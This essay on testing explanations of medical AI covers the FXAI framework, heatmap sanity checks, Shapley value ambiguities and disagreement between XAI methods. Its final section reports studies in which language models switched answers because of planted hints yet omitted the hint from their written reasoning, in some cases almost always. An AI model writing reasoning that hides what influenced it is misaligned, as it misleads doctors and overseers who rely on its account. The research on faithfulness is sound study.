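### The FXAI framework

In medical AI, an expert usually judges an explanation by looking at a heatmap and deciding whether it makes sense. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig compare this with a habit that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised in 1979. With enough effort, a biologist can think of an evolutionary advantage for any animal trait, so thinking of one proves very little. Similarly, a pathologist can usually find a reason why a heatmap highlights part of a slide.

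A team that included Mosig proposed an alternative, which is now known as FXAI, for falsifiable explanations in AI. Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models*, define an explanation as a hypothesis about the physical sample that further experiments could refute. The framework has six parts:

1. The sample is a physical object that researchers can find again, such as a numbered slice of tissue.
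2. In the primary experiment, they measure the sample and obtain data x, such as a microscope image.
3. The model takes x and returns a label y, such as "cancerous".
4. The model, or a separate method applied to it, also returns an interpretable output h, usually a heatmap. The complete output is f(x) = (y, h).
5. A person states a hypothesis that connects h with the sample, for example that the bright areas of the heatmap are tumour.
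6. In secondary experiments, researchers measure the same sample in other ways to see whether the predictions of the hypothesis come true.

The explanation is the hypothesis that researchers form from the heatmap, not the heatmap itself. The hypothesis has to be about the tissue because the network has already used the image. If a fault in the microscope caused the network to make an error, it could also mislead a pathologist who checked the heatmap against the same image. A different kind of measurement is less likely to have the same fault. For example, if the bright areas of the heatmap are tumour, tissue cut from them with a laser should contain more cancer-related mutations than tissue from the dark areas.

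Boge and Mosig also consider explanations that state the smallest change to the input that would alter the label. Researchers can test the network by making such a change to an image. To test whether the change would also alter the disease, they would have to make it in the patient, and they cannot reshape a tumour. FXAI avoids this problem because it only requires a second measurement of tissue that already exists.

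In the weaker form of the definition, the label and the heatmap may come from entirely separate calculations. In the stronger form, which Schuhmacher and colleagues call an intermediary explanation, the network first computes the heatmap from the data and then computes the label from the heatmap alone.

### A trial run on bowel cancer

Schuhmacher and colleagues tried the stronger form on 200 tissue samples from 190 patients. Of these samples, 100 were bowel cancer and 100 were cancer-free. They used half of the samples for training, a quarter for choosing the best version of the network and a quarter for the final test. They also scanned some samples on a second microscope, for a total of 488 measurements. The microscopes recorded how strongly each point of the tissue absorbed infrared light at 427 wavelengths. This absorption depends on the tissue's chemistry. The method needs no dye, so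 the slices remained intact for later experiments.

The network gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and these values form the heatmap. It then averages the values over the tissue and converts the average into a label. For training, the team labelled each patch of tissue by whether it came from a cancer sample, but did not label where in the patch the tumour was. Training rewarded the network for marking something in the cancerous patches and nothing in the cancer-free ones. The network could easily have succeeded by marking the whole of every cancerous patch, so the team also reduced the reward when it marked more than 95% of the tissue.

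On the test slides, the network recognised all of the cancerous ones and 98.2% of the cancer-free ones, an overall accuracy of 99.1%. The team's hypothesis was that the areas it marked were tumour or tissue associated with tumour. As the secondary experiment, they stained the same slices with hematoxylin and eosin, the standard dyes that make the structure of cells visible, and a pathologist outlined the tumour areas. The team measured the overlap between the marked area and the outlined area with the Dice score:

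Dice score = 2 × shared area / (marked area + outlined area)

The score is 0 if the areas do not overlap and 1 if they match exactly. Across 25 test slides it was 0.63 ± 0.18, which the team calls good agreement.

The score alone is weak evidence, because a heatmap that marked the whole slide would also score 0.63 if tumour filled 46% of the slide. The marked areas consistently lay inside the pathologist's outlines, which is more impressive. But a score of 0.63 then means the network marked only about 46% of the outlined area. The team attributes part of the gap to the special slides that infrared microscopy requires, on which stained tissue is harder to see and tumours are therefore harder to outline.

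The experiment also had two weaknesses as a test. The team did not state what score would have refuted the hypothesis, and without such a threshold almost any overlap can be counted as agreement. The staining was also not entirely new evidence, because a pathologist had already used stained slices to choose the training patches, so that each cancerous patch contained at least 20% tumour-related tissue. The team suggested a more independent test, searching for mutations in the marked areas, but did not do it.

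The study offers some evidence on whether requiring an explanation makes a system less accurate, as London fears. The team trained another version of the network on ordinary stained images and compared it with a standard network whose heatmaps came from a post hoc method. The version with the built-in heatmap classified the images slightly better. On ten further slides, its heatmaps also matched the tumours better, with an average Dice score of 0.66 against 0.55. In this single comparison on one kind of tissue, requiring a testable heatmap did not reduce accuracy.

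### Does the network use the tumour?

If a laboratory had found mutations wherever the heatmap was bright, this would have confirmed that the heatmap shows where the tumour is, but not that the label depends on the tumour.

In the weaker form of FXAI, the explanation can have nothing to do with how the system chose its label. For example, a network might label slides as cancerous based on the brand of scanner, which happens to predict cancer in the hospital's data. A separate program could then find tumours accurately and colour them red. The label and the coloured image together would satisfy the weaker definition. The hypothesis that the red areas are tumour would pass every laboratory test, even though the label depends on the scanner.

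The stronger form rules this out, because the label has to come from the heatmap. Schuhmacher and colleagues' network cannot label a slide "cancerous" if nothing in its heatmap is bright. But the same question arises about the heatmap. The network may brighten an area because of the cancer cells in it, a chemical change in the tissue around them, or a trace that the clinic leaves when it handles tumours. Any of these would make the bright area overlap with the tumour. To find out which is responsible, researchers have to alter the input and see whether the heatmap changes, or find slides on which the features occur separately.

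Boge and Mosig mention a simpler rival explanation, that the network picks out bright pixels rather than tumour, and say that the staining experiment tested it. But if every tumour in the study looked brighter than the tissue around it, both explanations predict the overlap that the team found, and the experiment could not distinguish between them.

A failed test would also be hard to interpret. Boge and Mosig say that it would cast doubt on both the heatmap and the network, and they count this vulnerability as an advantage. But the network might be right for reasons that the heatmap does not show, or the laboratory might have made a mistake. It would be unwise to discard a network with 99% accuracy because of one failed test, but the failure would be a good reason to check whether the accuracy came from something like the hospital marks in the pneumonia X-rays.

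### Measuring how well a hypothesis explains a result

How much an experiment supports an explanation depends on which rivals it can exclude. To make this precise, Boge and Mosig use a measure that Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, derived from the idea that a powerful explanation makes a fact much less surprising. For example, a geologist who finds bent layers of rock will accept an ancient earthquake as the explanation to the extent that an earthquake would make those bends less surprising. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the measure is:

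explanatory power = [P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | ¬E)]

P(H | E) is the probability of H if E is true, and P(H | ¬E) is its probability if E is false. The result is 1 if H guarantees E, −1 if H excludes E, and 0 if H makes no difference to E.

In an invented example, H is the hypothesis that a heatmap marks tumour. Its only rival, R, is that the heatmap marks an artefact, a flaw introduced when the laboratory prepared the tissue. Before any test, each has a probability of 0.5. Researchers then look for cancer-related mutations in the marked area. The probability of finding them (E) is 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if R is true.

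P(E) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

P(H | E) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

P(H | ¬E) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1

explanatory power of H = (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8

explanatory power of R = (0.1 − 0.9) / (0.1 + 0.9) = −0.8

If the researchers find mutations, the probability that the heatmap marks tumour rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If they find none, it falls to 0.1.

Suppose instead that they only ask a pathologist whether the heatmap looks plausible. The pathologist says yes with probability 0.9 if it marks tumour, but also with probability 0.8 if it marks the artefact, because the artefact tends to appear near tumours. The explanatory power of H for the pathologist's approval is only 0.23, and the approval raises the probability of H from 0.5 to just 0.53. An expert's approval is weak evidence if the expert would probably have approved a wrong heatmap too, and this is a better argument against relying on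 expert inspection than the general point that science does not defer to experts.

On the account Boge and Mosig adopt, a result rules out one of two rival hypotheses if both could explain the earlier evidence, but one strongly predicts the new result and the other strongly predicts its absence. For example, the failures of lime juice and boiled lemon juice ruled out the idea that any citrus juice cures scurvy. They therefore treat refutation as a matter of degree and say that readers should not take "falsifiable" in FXAI too strictly. That is reasonable for a result like a Dice score of 0.63, but it gives researchers more reason to say beforehand how probable each result would be under each hypothesis.

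The measure depends on what people believed before the test. If the researchers had already been 90% sure that the heatmap marked tumour, the explanatory power of H for the mutations would be only 0.33, since they would have expected to find the mutations anyway. Schupbach and Sprenger intend the measure only for hypotheses that already qualify as possible explanations. It cannot identify which hypotheses qualify, and would give a high score even to the flagpole's shadow as an explanation of the pole's height. *Causal Explanatory Power* (2019) argues that the measure does not capture how the explanatory power of a cause varies with background knowledge, and amends it.

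A more serious problem for medical AI is that the calculation includes only the rivals that someone has thought of. The example included only tumour and artefact. If the heatmap marked inflamed tissue with some tumour cells in it, the figure of 0.9 would be wrong, and the error would not show in the arithmetic.

### Agreement between tests and between methods

Scientists guard against rival explanations they haven't thought of by testing a result in several ways that are unlikely to share the same errors. Philosophers call this robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins described truth as "the intersection of independent lies". When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen moving in water, one possible explanation was a vital force in living matter. He ruled this out when he saw the same motion in inorganic particles. Varying other conditions, such as the container and the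 lighting, ruled out further explanations.

In the invented example, a second test with the same probabilities but different sources of error would raise the probability of H from 0.9 to about 0.99. If the second test went wrong whenever the first did, the probability would stay at 0.9. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that tests differ in the relevant sense when a new one can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. Staining another slice of the same tumour would therefore add little to Schuhmacher and colleagues' result. Sequencing its DNA would add more, because a flaw in the staining cannot produce mutations.

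This is also Boge and Mosig's answer to people who think that reliability is enough. They argue that researchers who have only a record of correct labels usually cannot estimate which conditions to vary. A hospital could vary the scanner, the season, the patients' ages and many other things. Someone who thinks that the network responds to tumour tissue has a better idea of what to test, such as slides that contain the tumour but not the features that usually appear with it. The argument is persuasive, but it shows the value of having a hypothesis, not of having confirmed one. Zech and colleagues needed only a suspicion that their network was using the hospital an image came from in order to design the training sets that exposed this.

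Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply robustness analysis to the XAI methods themselves. They propose two requirements:

- Explanation method robustness: a single method gives similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases.
- Explanatory robustness: several methods with the same purpose agree about the same case, and do not also agree when they are explaining different cases.

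A case here is an input together with its output, so two almost identical images with different labels can count as different cases. If d measures how far apart two things are, the first half of the first requirement is:

if d(case 1, case 2) < ε, then d(explanation 1, explanation 2) < δ

Researchers must choose the tolerances ε and δ to suit the purpose. The requirement that different cases get different explanations is meant to catch methods that agree only because they explain every case the same way. A method that always highlighted the middle of the image, for example, would be perfectly consistent and would agree with any other method that did the same. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions, since a network can have the same reason for its output in two different cases.

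They think both requirements are necessary, because two methods may each be consistent but contradict each other, and two erratic methods may agree by luck. They cite studies in which popular methods fail one requirement or the other. They also concede that consistent explanations can all be wrong, and that their work is purely conceptual. Nobody yet knows how strongly meeting the requirements correlates with being correct. To find out, researchers would have to study models whose correct explanations they already know.

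The first requirement can also count against a correct method. Suppose a network labels two similar slides cancerous, one because of its cell nuclei and the other because of a pen mark at the edge. A correct method would explain these similar cases very differently, and so would appear to fail. Agreement between methods can also mislead. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when scientists compare models instead of experiments, and XAI methods resemble models in this respect. LIME and SHAP, for example, both depend on hiding parts of an image, so if the grey patch used to hide a part itself confuses the network, both methods can make the same mistake.

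The two proposals test different links. Agreement among several XAI methods is some evidence that the heatmap shows what the network uses, while a laboratory finding of tumour under the heatmap is evidence about what the marked area contains. The claim that the network called the slide cancerous because of the tumour requires both kinds of evidence.

### Testing the reasons for a single patient's result

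Boge and Mosig's most detailed proposal concerns microsatellites, which are short, repeated stretches of DNA. In some bowel cancers, the genes that repair copying errors are defective, so errors build up in the microsatellites. Doctors want to identify these tumours, called unstable, because microsatellite status helps predict whether immune therapy will work. A team led by Jan Niehues trained a network to tell stable from unstable tumours on ordinary stained slides, then used Grad-CAM, a post hoc method, to produce heatmaps. For stable tumours, the heatmaps highlighted well-formed tissue with a lot of stroma, the supporting tissue around a tumour. For unstable tumours, they tended to highlight poorly formed glands and stroma full of immune cells.

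This fits what biologists know, since some of the defective genes produce abnormal proteins that the immune system treats as foreign, so immune cells move into the tumour. Boge and Mosig suggest two ways to test whether the highlighted areas have this composition. A laboratory could stain the slices for particular immune cells, or cut out the highlighted areas with a laser and measure which genes are active or which proteins are present. They admit that researchers would first have to make both the hypotheses and the measurements more precise, for instance by deciding how many immune cells are enough.

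Boge and Mosig also suggest building the explanation into the system. Separate models would locate the tumour, the stroma, the immune cells and the glands, and the final classifier would work from their results. A laboratory could then check each component. Boge and Mosig call this plan speculative and say there is no guarantee it would make the system more accurate or help it perform better on patients from new hospitals. But they claim it would let a laboratory check the reasons for an individual result whenever someone doubts it, for example when slides come from another laboratory that prepares tissue slightly differently.

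For microsatellites this advantage is small, because laboratories can determine their status directly by examining the tumour's DNA or its repair proteins. A doctor who doubts the network's answer can therefore check the answer more easily than the reasons for it.

The advantage is larger for predictions that nobody can check in time. Boge and Mosig mention work by Sebastian Foersch and colleagues on networks that predict how patients with bowel cancer will fare and respond to therapy. The networks' heatmaps matched known patterns of immune cells attacking a tumour. A laboratory can check for these cells today, without waiting five years to see whether the patient survives. If the cells are missing, the doctor has a specific reason to doubt the prediction. If they are present, the doctor knows more about this patient than from the network's average accuracy alone, though it still matters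 how well the cells predict survival and whether the network used them.

### Explaining the disease as well as the network

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig judge their own examples strictly. They accept that the tumour heatmaps help explain the network but not the cancer. They also discuss a later microsatellite network by Sophia Wagner and colleagues, which produces eight heatmaps for each slide. Those heatmaps highlighted features that biologists already associated with unstable tumours, such as mucus-rich areas. Because the researchers used this knowledge to interpret the heatmaps, the heatmaps yielded no new prediction that could test it.

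This result is disappointing for a scientist who wants to learn about cancer, but it is good for a doctor who has to decide whether to rely on the network, because a network that uses a familiar sign of disease is easier to supervise than one that uses an unknown sign. A tested explanation can therefore make a system more trustworthy even if it adds nothing new to our knowledge of the disease.

Boge and Mosig also imagine a lung cancer network with two heatmaps, one for tumour and one for tar. If a laboratory confirmed that both were present, they suggest, researchers could hypothesise that smoking, or another source of tar, had caused the patient's cancer. The laboratory results would not show that the tar caused this tumour, since people with tar in their lungs can also get cancer for other reasons.

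Their best example of an explanation that extends beyond the model comes from pharmacology. Christian Feldmann and colleagues (2021) trained models to distinguish compounds that act on two particular proteins from compounds that act on only one. They calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction by comparing predictions with and without it. In several of the two-protein compounds, the most important features together formed the structure of caffeine. The models also misclassified almost all of the few single-protein compounds that contained caffeine, which strongly suggests that they relied on it.

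This suggested the chemical hypothesis that the caffeine structure makes certain compounds act on both proteins. The researchers searched the literature and found a 2008 study of other caffeine-based compounds that acted on both. This supports the hypothesis, because the models had not learned from those compounds. But a search for published successes can easily miss failures. The misclassified compounds also count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, since they contain the caffeine structure and, as far as the data showed, act on only one of the proteins. Boge and Mosig suggest more demanding tests, such as altering the caffeine part of a compound to see whether it still acts on both, or comparing large, varied groups of compounds with and without the caffeine structure.

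In an earlier study by Feldmann and Jürgen Bajorath, models trained on one pair of proteins typically did no better than guessing on another pair. Chemists who know that a model relies on caffeine can see why it might not work on another pair, and can look for a different structure there.

### What nobody has tested yet

Examples like this are rare. Boge and Mosig reviewed recent work in pathology and found several explanations that could be tested by experiment, but researchers had not systematically tested them. Their argument that tested explanations would make medical AI more dependable therefore still relies mainly on the comparison with drugs and lemon juice. Researchers could test it directly by taking two groups of equally accurate networks, confirming explanations for only one group, and asking people to predict where each network will fail. If people predicted no better with the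 explanations than without them, the explanations would have added little to the record of accuracy.

The approach also has a limit that better experiments would not remove. Boge and Mosig restrict their proposal to the experimental natural sciences and exclude subjects that change their behaviour when they know that someone can predict it. Patients, unlike slices of tissue, can react in this way. If patients learn that a system recommends earlier treatment for those who report severe pain, some may exaggerate their pain, and the explanation will become less accurate. AI systems that recognise when someone is testing them raise a similar difficulty.

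## Do current methods correctly report how a model reaches its output?

A laboratory can confirm that the bright part of a heatmap contains tumour, but the network may have labelled the slide cancerous for another reason. Researchers rarely have a known answer against which to check an explanation of the network, because if they knew how it reached its output, they would not need the explanation. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. Researchers have instead devised tests that any method faithful to the model should pass, and several popular methods have failed them.

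### What the methods calculate

The simplest heatmap shows gradients. For each pixel x, a computer calculates ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the label's score S would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The pixels with the largest values appear brightest on the map.

A gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose a score rises with the amount of a certain stain, from 0 when there is none to 1 when the amount is 1, and then stays at 1 however much stain is added. For a slide with an amount of 3, slightly more or less stain changes nothing, so the gradient is 0, even though the score would be 0 without the stain. A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, and moving towards the real image in small steps:

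attribution = (x − baseline) × average gradient between the baseline and x

Between 0 and 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/3, so the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. Both methods are right about the stain, because a small change to it would not affect the score but removing all of it would.

Several other methods modify the gradient. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as the calculation passes back through the network. Grad-CAM, which Niehues's team used on bowel cancer slides, works on one of the network's last layers, whose coarse grids record where different patterns occur in the image. It weights each grid by its effect on the score, adds the grids together and stretches the result over the image, so its maps look blurred.

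LIME does not need access to the network's parameters, because it fits its formula to the network's output on partly hidden copies of the image. But someone has to choose the size of the patches, what replaces a hidden patch, and how much more weight to give copies that resemble the original. Any of these choices can change the picture the doctor sees.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change that would alter the output, the computer searches for the input x′ that is closest to x among those with a different label:

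minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Suppose a program gives patients 2 points for smoking and 1 point for every 10 units of blood pressure above 120, and flags anyone with at least 5 points. A smoker with a pressure of 155 scores 5.5. The program would not have flagged the same patient at 149, or a non-smoker at 155. Anyone can confirm both statements by running the program on the altered inputs. But which change is smaller depends on how one compares six units of blood pressure with giving up smoking. For images, the smallest change that alters the label can be noise that people cannot see. A pathologist learns nothing from being shown that change, even though it does alter the network's output.

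### Two versions of the Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In XAI, the features of the input are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time. Twenty features have more than two quintillion possible orders, so programs such as SHAP use approximations.

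While some features are still hidden, the calculation needs an assumption about their values. The two standard assumptions can lead to different answers.

Suppose a model takes two features of each X-ray as input, whether there is a metal marker in the corner and whether there is a cloudy patch in the lung. In the hospital's records, half of the images have both features and half have neither. The model returns 1 if the marker is present and 0 if it is not, and ignores the patch. Its average output is 0.5. For an image with both features the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and this difference is the amount to divide between the marker and the patch.

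The interventional version fills in a hidden feature with values from other images, whatever the revealed feature is. The conditional version fills it in only from images that match the revealed feature. The expected outputs are:

| What has been revealed | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marker only | 1 | 1 |
| Patch only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the patch alone is known. In the conditional version the patch implies that the marker is there too, so the expected output is 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives:

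Interventional: marker = (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5; patch = (0 + 0) / 2 = 0

Conditional: marker = (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25; patch = (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25

The interventional values show which features the model's calculation responds to, while the conditional values measure how much each feature tells us about the output. Someone who sees only the patch can predict the output as confidently as someone who sees only the marker, so the two features correctly receive equal conditional values. But a radiologist who took those values to mean that the model examines the lung would be wrong.

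The interventional version has a different drawback. Calculating it requires running the model on images with a marker but no patch, which never occur in the hospital's records. The simple rule in the example can handle these images, but a neural network that has never seen any like them may respond unpredictably. A chart of Shapley values doesn't show which version produced it, so the reader has to find out which one the software uses.

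*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature cannot capture some very simple functions when the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the X-ray example, the marker and the patch together would get a single score of 0.5 in both versions. This avoids the ambiguity only by leaving open which of the two the model uses.

### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

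If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones. If their heatmaps looked the same as those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps could not be showing how the images relate to the correct labels.

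Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random. Those maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a neural network.

In Integrated Gradients maps of a bird photograph, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of the network's layers were randomised. But which pixels counted for or against the label changed almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel gets an attribution of 0, whatever the network computes. A map of a white digit on a black background will therefore nearly always look like the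 digit.

Passing a parameter-randomisation check is only weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that turned the parameters into a meaningless pattern would also pass, because the pattern would change with the parameters. The checks can rule methods out, and developers still use them for this. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new image classifier and reports that randomising its parameters greatly changes its heatmaps.

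Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a study that tested seven heatmap methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays. The heatmaps located the conditions less reliably than human experts did. This is a good reason not to use them to find disease, but it does not prove that they misrepresent the networks. If a network relies on a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful heatmap should highlight that corner, even though a radiologist would mark it as wrong.

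### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

The team then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. One of their measures was feature agreement:

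feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

For a classifier that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on less than a tenth of their eleven most important words, where agreement meant giving a word the same rank and the same direction of effect. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, was only 0.001.

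Feature agreement scores can be misleadingly high. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features, and the team compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three features, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and two random lists would score 0.71 on average.

Some of the disagreement does not mean that any method is wrong. On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by its input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. One would expect this if the first pair measures the effect of small changes and the second measures the contribution compared with a baseline. For the stained slide, the correct value was 0 for the effect of small changes and 1 for the contribution compared with a baseline.

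To study how people resolve disagreements between explanation methods, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of explanations for the same output and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When they chose, they often chose SHAP, but its popularity is not evidence that its explanations were right.

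*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models for agreement between explanations as well as for accuracy. This changes the model rather than the explanation methods. The model may become simpler, so that different questions about it have similar answers. But the methods may instead have come to share an error, and their agreement alone cannot show which has happened.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

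Integrated Gradients and SHAP are popular partly because they satisfy two mathematical conditions. They are complete, meaning that the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline or average output. They are also linear, meaning that if the features contribute without interacting, each gets the score it would get on its own. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these conditions do not make the scores a reliable guide to how the model behaves.

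A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose it predicts a patient's risk of death from blood potassium, and both low and high levels are dangerous. The average predicted risk is 10%, and the model also predicts 10% for two patients, one with slightly low potassium and one with slightly high potassium. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires potassium's score to equal the patient's predicted risk minus the average, which is zero for both patients. A doctor might conclude that potassium does not affect the prediction, although it is the only feature the model uses. The doctor also could not tell from the two zeros that more potassium would lower the first patient's predicted risk and raise the second's.

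Bilodeau and colleagues show that this problem is general. They consider a user deciding between two hypotheses about a model, such as whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. They judge the user's method by how often it detects a behaviour that is present and how often it correctly rules out one that is absent. If the possible models are as varied as neural networks, no way of interpreting complete and linear scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. To illustrate the risk, they cite a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results.

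The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods could fail less often on real networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across a range of simple mathematical models, and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The problem does not arise for linear models, and plain gradients remain reliable for very small changes.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For the patient with high potassium, someone could enter a few higher and lower potassium values and read off the predicted risks. This is an experiment in Woodward's sense, and it needs no theory of how to divide credit among the features. It takes much more computation if many features have to change together, and it answers only the questions someone has thought to ask.

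### Are approximations good enough?

Two articles in 2021 argued that doctors should not rely on post hoc explanations. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues write that developers usually train a second, simpler model to imitate the outputs of the black box, then present it as the explanation. The simpler model may reach the same output in a different way, so it provides what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. It may also give very different explanations for two images that differ by only a few pixels. If the system makes a mistake, an imperfect imitation can make the cause harder to find.

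Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, similarly conclude that current methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation instead, including on data from other hospitals. Both articles oppose making explainability a condition for using medical AI. Babic and colleagues allow two exceptions: researchers may use approximations to generate hypotheses that they then test, and an inherently interpretable model may be preferable for decisions about fairness, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine.

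Babic and colleagues describe an explanation as the product of a second model that imitates the first. This describes LIME well but gradients poorly, because a gradient is computed from the network's own parameters. A gradient map shows exactly how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, and it misleads only if someone takes it to explain more than that. Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users ask what the system would output for slightly different inputs. This is close to what a counterfactual explanation provides and to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

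Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that an approximation can be useful even if it does not reproduce the model's reasoning. They observe that people rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often fail to describe how the experts reached their judgements. They also argue that approximations can give doctors a "functional understanding" of a system, including the ability to predict how its output would change with the input. They add that explanations can help doctors justify decisions and can make doctors who work with AI more accurate. These benefits depend on the users as well as the methods.

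The comparison with human experts is not very reassuring. If doctors sometimes invent reasons afterwards, we should check their explanations too, rather than accept invented ones from software. The argument about functional understanding is stronger, but it holds better for some methods than for others. SHAP and Integrated Gradients offer no general guarantee of predicting how the output would change. Counterfactual explanations and repeated runs of the model do better, because they show what the model actually returned for an altered input.

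Hatherley and colleagues also concede more than they need to when they cite Adebayo and colleagues as finding that post hoc methods produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Some of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested did, but plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the checks.

Cynthia Rudin, who favours inherently interpretable models, argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model. Schuster and Boge quote a more useful way of putting this from the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who treats explanation as a compromise between two costs:

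minimise a × (difference from the model) + b × (size of the explanation)

A complete copy of a network matches it exactly but is enormous, while a one-line rule may differ from it a great deal. As Rudin rightly says, a short explanation leaves something out, but the omission may not matter for the question at hand. Users need to know how much an explanation differs from the network, and with LIME they can find out by testing the formula's predictions against the network's.

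The debate continues in medical journals. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends XAI against its critics. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, finds largely the same problems that were raised in 2021: explanation methods are unstable, inconsistent with one another and limited in their fidelity to the model, and too few have been validated in clinics.

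### What language models write about their reasoning

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Unlike a post hoc explanation, this text can be part of the calculation, because the model takes in what it has already written when it produces the next word. But the model can also write reasoning that has little influence on its answer, as a pupil can copy an answer and then fill in the steps.

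One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to change that reasoning. If researchers insert a mistake and the answer stays the same, the answer probably did not depend on that step. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that an early study of this type found large differences in how much models relied on their written reasoning, and that the reasoning seemed less faithful in larger, more capable models.

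*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a different test, which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used in 2025. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six types of hint included a suggestion from the user, a visual pattern, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was added, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

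Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The accounts that left it out were longer on average than those that included it, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of honesty. Training that rewarded only correct final answers raised the rate modestly at first, then stopped helping. Models trained to exploit hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

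The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose a referral letter suggests pneumonia, and a language model changes its diagnosis to pneumonia because of the letter, but its written reasoning discusses only the cough and fever. A doctor who reads this reasoning will think the model has independently confirmed the letter.

The test detects when a model omits one influence, a hint that the researchers added themselves. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out that a model's true internal process may be too complex to establish, so researchers test for a known hint instead. A model that mentioned every hint could still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning.

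Later studies found that the results vary widely between models. Young tested twelve models whose parameters are public and found that they mentioned hints at rates from about 40% to 90%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The models also mentioned hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so a user who reads only the answer misses most of the mentions. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the information, but the difference may arise only because final answers are shorter.

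The measurements are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes findings that models rely more on their written steps when a problem requires more computation, and when developers have trained them specifically to reason. This makes sense because a model that can reach an answer in one pass does not need written steps, but on a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results to use them later. The steps are therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer on problems it could not solve without them, but it is hard to tell from the text alone which problems those are.

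### A sum that the model explained incorrectly

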